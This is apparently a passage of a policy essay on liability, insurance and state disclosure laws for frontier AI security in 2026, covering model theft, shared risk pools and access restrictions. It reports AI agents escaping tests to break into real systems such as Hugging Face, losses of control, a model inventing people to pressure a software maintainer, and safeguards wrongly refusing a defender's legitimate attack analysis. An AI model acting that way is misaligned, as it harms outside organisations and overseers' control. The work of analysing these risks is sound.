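Victims would often have trouble even getting a judgment against the company. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, separate defendants who can't pay from those nobody identifies, because earlier writers had often treated the two as the same problem. Suppose the company in the example could pay any sum, but victims could hold it responsible for only one theft in five. It would expect each theft to cost it $10 billion plus a fifth of $200 billion, or $50 billion. This weakens its incentive exactly as much as the $50 billion limit on its assets did.

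For stolen models, one in five seems optimistic. A hospital would have to show that the attacker used this company's model rather than an open-weight model of similar ability, and that better security would have prevented the theft. The thief won't help prove either point, and the company holds most of the evidence about its own security. A leaked software flaw would be even harder to trace, because the attacker might have found it independently.

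When a criminal uses a stolen model to cause harm, the company may also escape liability, because courts often treat a deliberate crime by somebody else as breaking the chain of responsibility unless the defendant should have foreseen it. An AI company could hardly call theft unforeseeable. Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that states, or insiders working for them, might gain access to its models, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) finds a precedent in nuclear law for holding operators liable when they fail to provide adequate security. But American courts are also reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses when the parties had no prior relationship, and much of the harm from a cyberattack is financial.

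Liability should work better when a company's own test reaches a real system, because the company has logs of what its model did and no criminal is involved. A complaint described in Athrappully's *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (2026) cites a California law that stops a developer from arguing in its defense that its AI acted autonomously. But the parties can still blame one another. The National Law Review's *Rogue AI* points out that responsibility is divided when a developer, an evaluator and a customer each control part of a system.

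Four nonprofits filed that complaint on 12 November against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division. They want an order forbidding the companies to develop anything more capable than their current best models. Such an order would take effect before any harm occurred, so nobody would need to trace an attack or collect damages from a bankrupt company. But the nonprofits are asking a judge to halt an industry under general laws on unfair business practices, which is a lot to expect of one court.

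### Insurance

Shavell considered requiring dangerous businesses to buy insurance, as most American states require of drivers. In the example, a fair premium to cover the $200 billion of other people's losses would be $10 billion a year without the security measure and $4 billion with it. The company would save $6 billion in premiums by spending $1 billion on security. It would also have to count the premium when deciding whether the model was worth building.

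This only works if the insurer can judge how good the security is. If it can't, the premium stays the same whatever the company does, and the insurer pays for any disaster. In Shavell's model, a fully insured company then takes no care, which is worse than having no insurance. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) includes the same condition and also warns that financial requirements can keep out small firms that ought to be in business. An insurer of Anthropic would need access to the caveats the company redacted from its Risk Report, and staff who could understand them.

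Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that many insurers base their AI policies on simulations of how often a system makes mistakes, which amounts to a kind of audit. But the sums insured are small. Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, offers cover of up to $50 million for errors by AI models, so it would take 4,000 such policies to cover $200 billion. The head of Testudo, a British insurer of AI risks, said the biggest AI companies were willing to buy billions of dollars of cover but that it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth".

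Anthropic concedes in its prospectus that even the whole insurance industry might not be able to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Insurers worry most that many customers could suffer losses at once. An executive at the insurance broker Aon said insurers could absorb one loss of $400 million but not 10,000 claims from a single AI provider's error, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026). A stolen model could cause simultaneous losses like these, because whoever had it could attack thousands of businesses in the same week.

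Some victims will have cyber insurance of their own. Leading cyber insurers now explicitly cover security failures caused by AI, but often with low limits, so a $5 million policy might pay only $500,000 for such a failure. Some exclude any event in which one AI failure affects many customers. General liability insurers have gone further. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* reports that they had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI across 49 states by the middle of 2026.

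### The nuclear model and proposals for AI

The United States met a similar problem when it opened nuclear power to private companies. Electricity companies largely refused to build plants without affordable insurance. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes how the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 dealt with this. The Act placed liability on the plant's operator, required insurance and promised government money for losses beyond the insured amount. Under the current version, each site carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the country's reactors contribute up to roughly $160 million per reactor, bringing the total to about $16 billion. Operators owe nothing beyond that, and Congress would have to decide whether to pay the rest.

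Nuclear insurance shows that private insurers can price a rare disaster. A single insurance pool covers American nuclear plants, works hard to assess each site separately, and has been profitable. But its policy limits protect it from the largest losses.

The ceiling on total liability creates the judgment-proof problem by law, even for a company with plenty of money. If the company in the example owed outsiders at most $16 billion, the security measure would save it about $0.8 billion a year, so it would refuse to pay $1 billion for it. European ceilings can be lower still. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) describes the Paris Convention's three layers of cover, provided by private insurers, the national government and the member states jointly, that total at least €1.5 billion.

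*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes that frontier AI developers bear strict liability for catastrophic events, up to a limit, and be required to insure against it. Liability would be exclusive, so victims would claim from the developer alone and wouldn't have to work out whether its suppliers or evaluators were also at fault.

Critics doubt the nuclear comparison because nuclear weapons have central control and clear physical limits. *Catastrophic Liability* replies that its comparison is with civilian power stations. That doesn't help much with stolen models, because radiation comes from a plant that everyone can find, while a copied model can run anywhere and its attacks look like other attacks. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* also expects disputes over what counts as an AI incident and how much cover each kind should require.

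A shared pool would also be harder to fund for AI than for nuclear power, because the United States has more than 90 reactors but only about five leading AI developers. To raise $200 billion, each developer would have to promise $40 billion. But the pool would have the large benefit that each company would stand to lose money from its rivals' poor security. American nuclear operators are in that position, and after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 they set up an institute that inspects all their plants.

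In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil suggested that courts award punitive damages after a small accident to reflect the large one that could have happened. The company might not have enough assets to pay for the large one. Suppose there are ten small incidents for every theft that leaves $160 billion unpaid. An extra $16 billion for each small incident would cover the unpaid amount, and a rich company could pay it. The lapses of 2026 look like the cases Weil had in mind. But a court would have to guess the ratio of small incidents to thefts. The US Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the ordinary compensation, so awards for incidents that did little damage would be small.

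Some people in the industry want the government to cover liabilities that insurers won't. Free coverage would weaken companies' incentive to prevent harm, because taxpayers would carry the risk and companies would still ignore it in their decisions. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) proposes that the government charge each developer a fee based on its risk, which would preserve the incentive. Somebody would still have to estimate the risk, but an official who sets the fee could at least demand to inspect the company's security.

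### When rivals don't buy the same security

Strict security slows research, so it costs a company more when its rivals do without it. Suppose the $1 billion measure also delays new models, and the delay moves $3 billion a year in profit to any rival that hasn't adopted the measure. Liability still makes the measure worth $1.5 billion to each company. The table shows one company's yearly gain or loss in billions of dollars.

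| | Rival buys the measure | Rival refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Company buys | +0.5 | −2.5 |
| Company refuses | +3.0 | 0 |

Each company gains more by refusing to buy the measure, whatever its rival does. Both therefore refuse, although both would be better off if both bought it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A rule that applied to both would remove the $3 billion penalty, and each might sincerely ask for one while refusing to act alone.

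Both OpenAI and Anthropic have asked for measures that cover the whole industry. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* quotes OpenAI's spokesperson Drew Pusateri, who responded to a lawsuit by Florida by calling for policies for "the entire AI industry – not just one company". Anthropic said in August that the world would benefit from a lawful and verifiable way to slow the whole industry down, which would need the government's involvement. Mowshowitz takes the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will not slow down alone.

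An AI company growing as fast as Anthropic can lose billions of dollars by releasing a model a month late. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45 per cent in the third quarter, to $16.8 billion, and Mowshowitz considered this a poor result.

### What the companies did in 2026

Anthropic made a large effort on security before any outside body required it. In early April it redirected roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features. Some researchers temporarily moved from model training to security and safeguards. The company cut the number of accounts with standing access to weights or customer data, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their normal work.

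This is good evidence that a company's own incentives can be strong. But the effort was weaker where the company had less to lose, which also fits the model. Anthropic wrote that it had overlooked evaluations in this effort, especially those run by outside firms. An escape from a test mostly threatened people outside the company, while a theft of weights or customer data would have hurt Anthropic badly.

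Both companies also paused work after the summer's incidents. In August, Anthropic said it had stopped outside cyber tests of unreleased models and had paused its own cyber tests for a shorter time. For several weeks, it paused the riskier parts of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. Most of that training had resumed by the end of August. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in August. In September, it said it had stopped training its most capable models and would not resume without additional safeguards.

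These pauses cost the companies real money and no regulator had ordered them, which is evidence that AI companies don't care only about speed. But both companies paused after publicly known incidents, when they were under pressure to act, and because they paused in the same months, each lost less ground to the other. Concern for reputation can explain why a company responds to a visible failure, but it gives the company much less reason to prevent a theft that nobody is likely to discover.

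Investors added little to the pressure. Nearly a third of the 335 pages in Anthropic's prospectus covered risks, and NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports a warning that AI safety failures could damage the company's brand and business. Less than four months after Anthropic first disclosed that its models had broken into real organisations, it sold its shares above its original price range, and they opened 34 per cent above the sale price. Perhaps investors believed the company had fixed the problems. They may also have seen that most of the harm would fall on other people, which gives a shareholder little reason to sell.

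Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that is supposed to make it consider those people. Its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of others its conduct affects, and its stated purpose of developing AI for humanity's benefit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that a trust whose members have no financial stake generally chooses most of the board. This structure could change the company's decisions even if the directors gave outsiders fairly little weight. In the example, a company that counted each dollar of other people's losses as 12 cents of its own would buy the $1 billion measure.

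But outsiders can't enforce the duty, because under Delaware law only stockholders can sue over it. Mowshowitz thinks the trust seems meant for good corporate governance, not AI safety, and notes that the founders and employees together can overrule it.

Anthropic had already weakened one of its main promises in February. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safeguards to the abilities of its models, had included a pledge to pause development if the safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the new version dropped that pledge, and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The prisoner's dilemma predicts this change, because keeping the old promise would have put Anthropic at the greatest disadvantage when a rival was close behind.

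The argument for the new policy is fairly good when applied to releasing a model but poor when applied to guarding one. According to *Anthropic's Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026), Anthropic said in June that many other companies might have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months and might release them without similar safeguards. A company that paused alone might then give up its lead without making the world much safer. But a model stolen from Anthropic could still do harm even if rivals were careless with theirs.

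On the day of the share sale, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to make sure its systems were safe, and said, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure." He may well mean it, but the company had dropped a more specific promise nine months earlier, and nobody outside the company could have stopped it from doing so.

The strongest evidence against relying on a company's own incentives is that Anthropic started searching its old tests for escapes only after OpenAI disclosed an incident. The search was a much smaller step than a pause and could hardly have threatened Anthropic's lead over competitors. But a company that looks for its own mistakes may find something it has to disclose, which can make it reluctant to look, and liability can make it more reluctant. The National Law Review advises companies to treat their safety records as future court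 exhibits, which gives companies a reason to keep fewer records unless the law requires record-keeping.

Branch (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*, concludes that legally enforceable standards should replace the discretion of companies with a commercial interest in moving quickly. He works for Public Citizen, one of the nonprofits that later sued the companies, but the delayed search supports his argument. Arnold's objection goes beyond incentives, because he considers it "a recipe for failure" to ask commercial companies to defend themselves against a determined state. Even a company that took full account of other people's losses could not grant its staff security clearances or collect secret intelligence about the people trying to steal from it.

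## Whether one holder is safer than several

If no AI company can keep out a determined state, one response is to let fewer companies hold dangerous models, because thieves would have one copy to target instead of four or five. But many people who worry about these models think too few companies control them already.

Poor security and concentrated control are separate complaints, though both concern the same few companies. A company could guard a model perfectly and still decide by itself who benefits from it, and sharing control among many organisations would not guarantee good security. The remedies also conflict. Keeping the weights in fewer places and limiting who can access them makes theft harder, but it leaves more of the decisions to the holder. More holders, or published weights, would spread control and make leaks more likely.

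Some of this conflict is avoidable. The number of organisations that have the weights doesn't determine how many people can use the model or have a say over it. Hosted access lets millions of people use a model without creating another copy for a thief to take. A holder could also give outsiders a vote on who gets access while keeping the weights to itself. But a second company with an equally dangerous model gives thieves a second target.

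### The chance of a leak

Suppose, for illustration only, that each holder has a 5 per cent chance of leaking its weights in any year, independently of the others. Nobody knows the real figure. The chance that at least one of n holders leaks within t years is then

1 − 0.95^(n × t)

Real companies share suppliers, such as the evaluator in Anthropic's four incidents, so their risks are not independent. Suppose one supplier also serves every holder and has a 3 per cent chance each year of a failure that exposes them all. The yearly chance of at least one leak for n holders becomes 1 − 0.97 × 0.95^n.

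| Chance of at least one leak | One holder | Four holders |
|---|---|---|
| Within a year, independent holders | 5.0% | 18.5% |
| Within five years, independent holders | 22.6% | 64.2% |
| Within a year, with the shared supplier | 7.9% | 21.0% |
| Within five years, with the shared supplier | 33.6% | 69.2% |

With four holders, the supplier adds only about 2.5 percentage points to the yearly chance that something leaks, but it raises the chance that all four lose their weights in the same year from about 1 in 160,000 to about 3 per cent. Anyone who broke into the supplier would be sure of getting the best of the four models.

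Four independent holders would be as safe as one only if each cut its yearly chance of a leak to about 1.3 per cent. A sole holder might also find it easier to install slow and expensive defences, because it would have no rival to fall behind. But every spy agency would concentrate on it, and if the extra attention raised its yearly chance of a leak above 18.5 per cent, it would be no safer than the four. It would also have no competitor whose mistakes might prompt it to look for its own. Anthropic, for example, searched its old tests only after OpenAI had disclosed an escape.

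### When the first leak does most of the harm

The chance of at least one leak is the right measure if the holders have similar models and the thief sells or publishes the stolen model. After the first leak, anyone who wants such a model can get one, so a second leak adds little.

If the thief keeps the copy secret, as an intelligence service would, a second theft gives the model to a second attacker. Leaks of discoveries also add up, since each company's models find somewhat different flaws. In these cases the expected number of leaks is a better measure. Without the supplier, it is 0.05 a year for one holder and 0.2 for four.

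The number of holders may hardly matter for tests that reach real systems. An escaped agent harms whoever it reaches, so the total harm depends on how many risky tests the industry runs and how carefully it runs them. One company running 100 such tests is about as dangerous as four equally careful companies running 25 each.

A leak also matters less once open-weight models catch up. If they take five months to match a capability, the chance that it leaks before then is 2.1 per cent with one holder and 8.2 per cent with four. The five-year figures cover many such periods, and in any of them a thief would get the newest capability.

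### Security set by the weakest holder

When holders are not equally well guarded, a thief can pick the easiest target, and strong security at the other companies then protects nobody. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, called this the weakest-link rule, where everyone gets only as much protection as the least careful member provides. He contrasted it with a best-shot rule, under which only the largest contribution counts.

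Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* works out how the weakest-link rule affects people's choices. Suppose each member gains v if the system holds, and each unit of effort costs the member c. Let P(x) be the chance that the system holds when the smallest effort anyone makes is x. A member adds effort until v × P′(x) = c, where P′(x) is the increase in that chance from one more unit, but never goes beyond the lowest effort among the others, because the extra would change nothing. The member with the lowest ratio of v to c therefore sets the level for everyone.

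Suppose, for example, that the chance of a theft is e^(−x). A member free to choose its own level of security stops adding more when the chance of theft has fallen to c/v. If c/v is 5 per cent for three holders and 20 per cent for a fourth, the chance of theft is 20 per cent, whatever the first three prefer. If all four gain equally from security and chose the level best for the group, the chance of theft would be the average of their four ratios, 8.75 per cent.

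Varian concluded that such a system becomes less reliable as members join, because a larger group is more likely to include somebody for whom security is expensive. If the members are identical, however, he found that their number makes no difference and that they choose the level of security that is best for the group. That offers little reassurance here, because he defines "best" by the members' own gains alone, while most of the harm from a stolen model falls on outsiders.

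More hopefully, Hirshleifer also found that people shirk less under the weakest-link rule than in ordinary group efforts, because nobody can leave the job to someone else. Harrison and Hirshleifer confirmed this with laboratory experiments in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (1989). But their players moved in sequence and could see earlier choices, while AI companies can see very little of one another's security. Still, a real holder also wants to protect its own trade secrets, so the three careful companies in the example would probably not drop all the way to the fourth one's level.

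The weakest-link rule strengthens the case for a common minimum standard. Varian shows that strict liability generally fails under this rule. A member that expects full compensation for someone else's failure has no reason to guard its own part of the system, yet the system's security depends on every part. Negligence works better because each member's best choice is to meet the court's standard of care as long as the others do.

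Finding software flaws is closer to a best-shot problem. If one company finds a flaw and gets it fixed, everyone is safer, however little the other companies found. Several holders searching separately should therefore find more flaws than one would, although best-shot problems also tempt people most to leave the work to others. OpenAI and Anthropic both found the cryptographic weaknesses announced in December, so the world would probably have learned of them even if only one company had looked.

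### More holders and mistaken releases

A dangerous model can also spread because its holder decides to release it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, showed why this becomes more likely with more holders, even if all of them mean well. Suppose several people can each take an action that affects everyone, and each judges its value with some random error. Whether anyone acts then depends on the most optimistic person's judgment. If the action is harmful and each of N people independently has a chance p of wrongly thinking it good, the chance that at least one of them takes it is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

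In one example, the harm from acting is as large as the typical error in judging it. A single person then acts wrongly about 16 per cent of the time, while at least one of four people does so about 50 per cent of the time.

By the same calculation, several holders are better than one when a release would do good. If the benefit is as large as the typical error in estimating it, a sole holder wrongly withholds the model 16 per cent of the time, while all four would withhold it less than 0.1 per cent of the time. So whether more holders are better depends partly on which mistake is worse. Nobody can take back published weights, but a company that was too cautious can release its model a month later. The curse is therefore a stronger argument against letting many companies publish weights than against letting many sell hosted access.

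One of their historical cases involved the same conflict between security and control. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and each kept it secret. Staff at the Progressive, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism and published it because they believed secrecy let a small elite make nuclear policy without public scrutiny.

AI companies don't fit the model exactly. They earn money from a release, which makes a mistaken one more likely than the model predicts. They also watch one another, so their errors are not independent. When Zhipu held back GLM-5.3's weights in August, it first gave access to selected partners and described the plan in language that Baptista and Chen thought echoed Project Glasswing. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, told them he knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese laboratory had publicly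 justified such a delay on safety grounds. Anthropic's example may have delayed the release by two weeks. Zhipu then published the weights, which it could do without anyone else's agreement.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position follow existing laws, hold a majority vote, or act only if they think a majority would agree. Even people who can't communicate can set a higher bar for acting on their own estimates. In one version of the model with two people, each should act only if the value looks greater than 0.54 times the typical error. With four people, the threshold rises to the typical error itself. National laws don't solve the problem across borders, because the country that is most optimistic about a release will allow it. Who should vote is also debatable, since an action that only a few people can take may affect millions.

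The forum post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that history doesn't support the theory, and the three philosophers partly concede this. Much progress came from people who defied their contemporaries, and a vote among officials with access would probably have stopped Daniel Ellsberg from leaking the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going. The philosophers reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies discouraged dissent so strongly that the curse may have corrected a bias against acting. Software companies in 2026 seem to have no such bias against releasing products.

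### What a sole holder decides for everyone else

*After Mythos*, by ARI, an American group that campaigns on AI policy, describes Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview as responsible but voluntary, and argues that little would reliably compel the next developer to do the same. It cites the allegation that OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex as a high cyber risk and then released it without some of the safeguards that rating called for. ARI also points out that no single developer, however careful, can govern the spread of a capability, because research, open weights and distillation are outside its control.

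A sole holder also decides what its users are allowed to know. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June, it routed risky requests to an older model and notified the user, except when a request looked like an attempt at distillation. Researchers objected, and Anthropic apologised and made the switch visible two days after the release, as the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) recounts. The harm was small, but without a rival model of similar ability, the researchers could have complained but not switched to another model.

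The choice of partners had larger consequences. All eleven of Project Glasswing's launch partners are based in the United States, and within days of the announcement senior American financial officials met the heads of major US banks to discuss the model. Foreigners benefit when Microsoft or the Linux Foundation fixes widely used software. But a bank in Brazil or a small hospital group also runs its own software, and nobody with access to the model had a particular reason to examine it.

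Defenders can lose access to a model while they are under attack. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with Claude models, but their safeguards misclassified the work as an attempt to build an exploit. Hugging Face used open-weight models instead, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. In a letter the same month, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, argued that defenders need models comparable to those attackers have. Nvidia has a financial interest in open models because it sells the chips people run them on, but Hugging Face's experience supports the argument. A holder could avoid blocking defenders by approving them in advance, as Anthropic now does through its verification programme, though a small firm may not think to apply until after an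 attack.

Foreign governments have a further reason to worry. The Stimson Center argues that the US order of June, which barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos, showed that Washington could withhold American AI at will, and that countries might turn to Chinese models as a result. The risk is real, but the article names no government that has switched. At least one large European company switched for a more ordinary reason. The digital bank Revolut moved 2,000 engineers from Claude and OpenAI's Codex to Chinese open-weight models and cut its coding costs by 90 per cent, according to Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?*

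### The dispute over restricted access

A Stimson Center article argues more broadly that restricting access concentrates power in a few companies and agencies, and that it takes money and attention away from patching, which would help against any attacker with any model. The article concedes that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos, the first model of its kind.

The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* argues that the greater risk at present is that government restrictions on open models will harm innovation and liberty. Open models do make it harder for a company or a government to control what people can use. But the paper plays down the important fact that nobody can cut off a criminal who is running published weights.

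In the main reply to the Stimson Center, Fasano and colleagues argue on Anthropic's behalf that restriction gives defenders a head start on patching. They also accept that GLM-5.3's abilities can help defenders.

The length of the head start depends on what the restriction was meant to prevent. OpenAI released the comparable GPT-5.5 sixteen days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The partners therefore gained about two weeks, plus their earlier several weeks of private access, over paying customers whom the seller could watch and ban. They gained almost five months over people running a similar model with no safeguards. In June the Stimson Center had expected an open model as capable as Mythos within a year, and one arrived in two months. The restriction also did nothing to slow Zhipu, which had trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find flaws. Axios reported that the model beat Fable 5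 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, although Fable 5's safeguards may have lowered its score.

The partners and Anthropic had produced about 9,300 patches by early October, or roughly 1,550 a month. Even if every patch had fixed one of the 33,000 serious flaws, fixing the rest at that rate would have taken another 15 months. No restriction by one company could have lasted that long, so the partners could only hope to fix the most dangerous flaws first. Anthropic's totals don't show whether they did.

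Some people doubt that the head start was needed. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, recalls arguing in early October that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos in April. More than a month after Zhipu published GLM-5.3's weights, he saw little public evidence that much had changed. He contrasted this with what the podcast host Rob Wiblin had said in April, that Mythos in the hands of criminals or hostile states would be "an actual disaster".

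Lambert's comparison has a weakness, because an attacker using GLM-5.3 in September faced software that defenders had been repairing for months. In April, none of the flaws would have been fixed. The repairs covered only about 7 per cent of them, so the difference may have been small, unless the partners fixed the most dangerous flaws first.

In late October, so many critical flaws were disclosed in widely used software, including the code-hosting system GitLab, that people spoke of "Black October", and the Wall Street Journal reported that emergency response teams were overstretched. These events made Lambert nervous about his view. He wrote that he largely stood by it but was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word. The disclosures don't settle the question, because defenders also use AI to find flaws, and the number of disclosures partly reflects their work.

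He also describes an experiment by Epoch AI, whose researchers used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could copy files from the computer of any Firefox user who visited it. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had been one of the most successful users of Mythos Preview. If a well-funded organisation with early access was still exposed in the autumn, organisations without early access were presumably more exposed.

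The Stimson Center is therefore right that repair matters more than access in the long run, but its claim that restriction diverted resources from repair is weaker. Project Glasswing combined restriction with repair, and Anthropic paid for much of the partners' use of the model. The government's proposal to cut $700 million from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's 2027 budget was a clearer threat to repair.

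## Laws on disclosure, security standards and release

Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* points out that when Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview, no regulator could have required it to do so or stopped it from selling the model. Several American states and the European Union now have laws on frontier models. Most of the American rules concern what a company must publish or report. Very few rules anywhere require a particular level of security or let an official stop a company from using a dangerous model.

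One way to test these rules is to check whether they cover the lapses of 2026. A useful law should cover at least some of them: a stolen model (if a theft occurs), a vendor's staff using a model without permission, or a test that reaches real systems.

### Incident reports in California

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Most of its duties apply to large developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

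A large developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. The framework must cover how the company protects unreleased model weights, but the law sets no minimum for that protection. The company must also publish a report on each new model when it first lets outsiders use it. It may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt.

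A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

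Developers have 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) lists four kinds of incident:

- someone reaches, changes or copies the weights without authorisation, and death or bodily injury results
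- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results
- a model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk (a test designed to produce this behaviour doesn't count)

A company that discovers the theft of its best model doesn't have to report it if the theft has injured nobody. Large financial losses may not count either. If a thief used the model to take $500 million from banks, nobody would be injured and the loss would be below the $1 billion threshold. If the thief took $2 billion but directed the attack personally, the company could argue that the model had acted under human oversight, so the harm fell outside the definition of catastrophic risk.

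The injury condition also makes the 15-day deadline nearly useless when a model is stolen. Hospitals and banks need a warning before the first attack, but the 15 days begin only once the company has discovered an injury that resulted from the theft. The attacker is unlikely to reveal which model was involved, so the 15 days might never begin.

SB 53's whistleblower provisions define incidents more widely, to include thefts that lead to property damage or loss. But that definition only helps determine which employees the law protects, and does not require the company to report such thefts. An employee whose job covers these incidents can tell the attorney general about a theft if they reasonably believe it creates a substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, and the company may not retaliate.

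Most of the other lapses of 2026 also fall outside the reporting duty. The contractors who used Mythos Preview in April never reached its weights and injured nobody. OpenAI lost control of its agents at Hugging Face, but nobody was injured there either. That case might fit the last item on the list, since the test was designed to elicit hacking, not deception of OpenAI. But the state would have to show that the agents deceived the company and that catastrophic risk materially increased. Mythos 5 invented people to pressure a GitHub maintainer, but the definition doesn't cover deception of outsiders.

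Starting in 2027, the state's emergency office must publish anonymised totals of the incidents it has reviewed. The first report could well show few or no incidents, even though it covers a year in which OpenAI allegedly told investigators of more than 80 losses of control.

SB 53 has more force when a company breaks its own published promises. Anthropic's contractor platforms still lacked its filters against biological weapons for about three months after the law took effect. If Anthropic's framework promised those filters on those platforms, California could seek a penalty without showing that anyone was harmed. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, equal to about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate, and only the attorney general can sue for it.

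### The definition New York repealed

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026) lists the same four kinds of incident as California's law, including the same injury condition for stolen weights. But the reporting deadline is much shorter. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) requires a developer to report within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred, or of learning facts that support a reasonable belief that one has. A company therefore can't wait until an internal investigation is complete to report.

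The reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that this department has been a leader in cybersecurity regulation for almost a decade, so it should have more relevant experience than an emergency agency. Large developers each pay a proportional share of the office's costs. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* (2026) lists maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties, as in California.

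New York had earlier adopted a much better definition. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025. Its text, reproduced by Counsel Stack, defined a "safety incident" to include the theft or escape of weights, unauthorised use of a frontier model, the critical failure of technical controls, and a model acting without a user's request. Such an event counted if it gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", even if nobody was injured. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

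That list closely matches the lapses of 2026. The contractors' use of Mythos Preview was unauthorised, the missing biological filters were a failure of controls, and the agents at Hugging Face did things no user had requested. New York would still have had to show that each event demonstrated an increased risk.

Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" and agreed with the legislature to align it with California's law. She signed the replacement on 27 March 2026. Eleven days later, the unauthorised users in Bloomberg's report began using Mythos Preview.

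Her objection was partly right, because a company could spend the whole 72 hours arguing about whether a suspicious login demonstrated an increased risk. A common definition in two large states also makes compliance simpler. But the law could have been specific without the injury condition. A duty to report any unauthorised copying of the weights would have been clearer than either version.

The new office may be able to fix some of this. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (Public.Law, 2026) lets it make rules and consider additional reporting requirements. California's emergency office doesn't have such broad authority. But if the New York office required reports of every theft, a company could object that it was widening a definition the legislature had deliberately narrowed.

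The federal government may also try to overturn California's and New York's laws. An executive order by President Trump directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine considers both laws prime targets. Both states already let developers report incidents under a designated federal standard instead of the state's own, but only if the federal standard is substantially equivalent or stricter.

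### Outside audits

Illinois went further than either state when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The law is based largely on the other two, but Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) identifies yearly independent audits as the notable addition.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 |
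| Deadline for an ordinary incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | State emergency agency and attorney general |
| Must a company report a theft of weights that injures nobody? | No | No | No |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
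| First public totals of incidents | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |

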